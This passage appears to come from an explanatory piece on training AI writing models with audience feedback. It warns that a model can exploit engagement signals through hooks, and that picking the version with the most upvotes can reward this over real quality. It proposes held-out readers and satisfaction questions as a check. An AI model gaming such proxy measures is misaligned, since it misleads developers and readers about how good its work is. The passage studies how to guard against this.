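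A developer could also train on other judgments and use audience outcomes only to test the result. The writing model then gets no direct reward for exploiting those outcomes, but the developer gives up a cheap source of training data. Repeated testing can bring the problem back. Releasing whichever of ten versions of a model gets the most upvotes is the same as choosing the best of ten works by audience score, and most of the winner's lead may come from its hooks. The developer could reserve a separate group of readers for one final comparison and ask them about satisfaction as well as collecting their votes, which would help show whether the chosen version is better.
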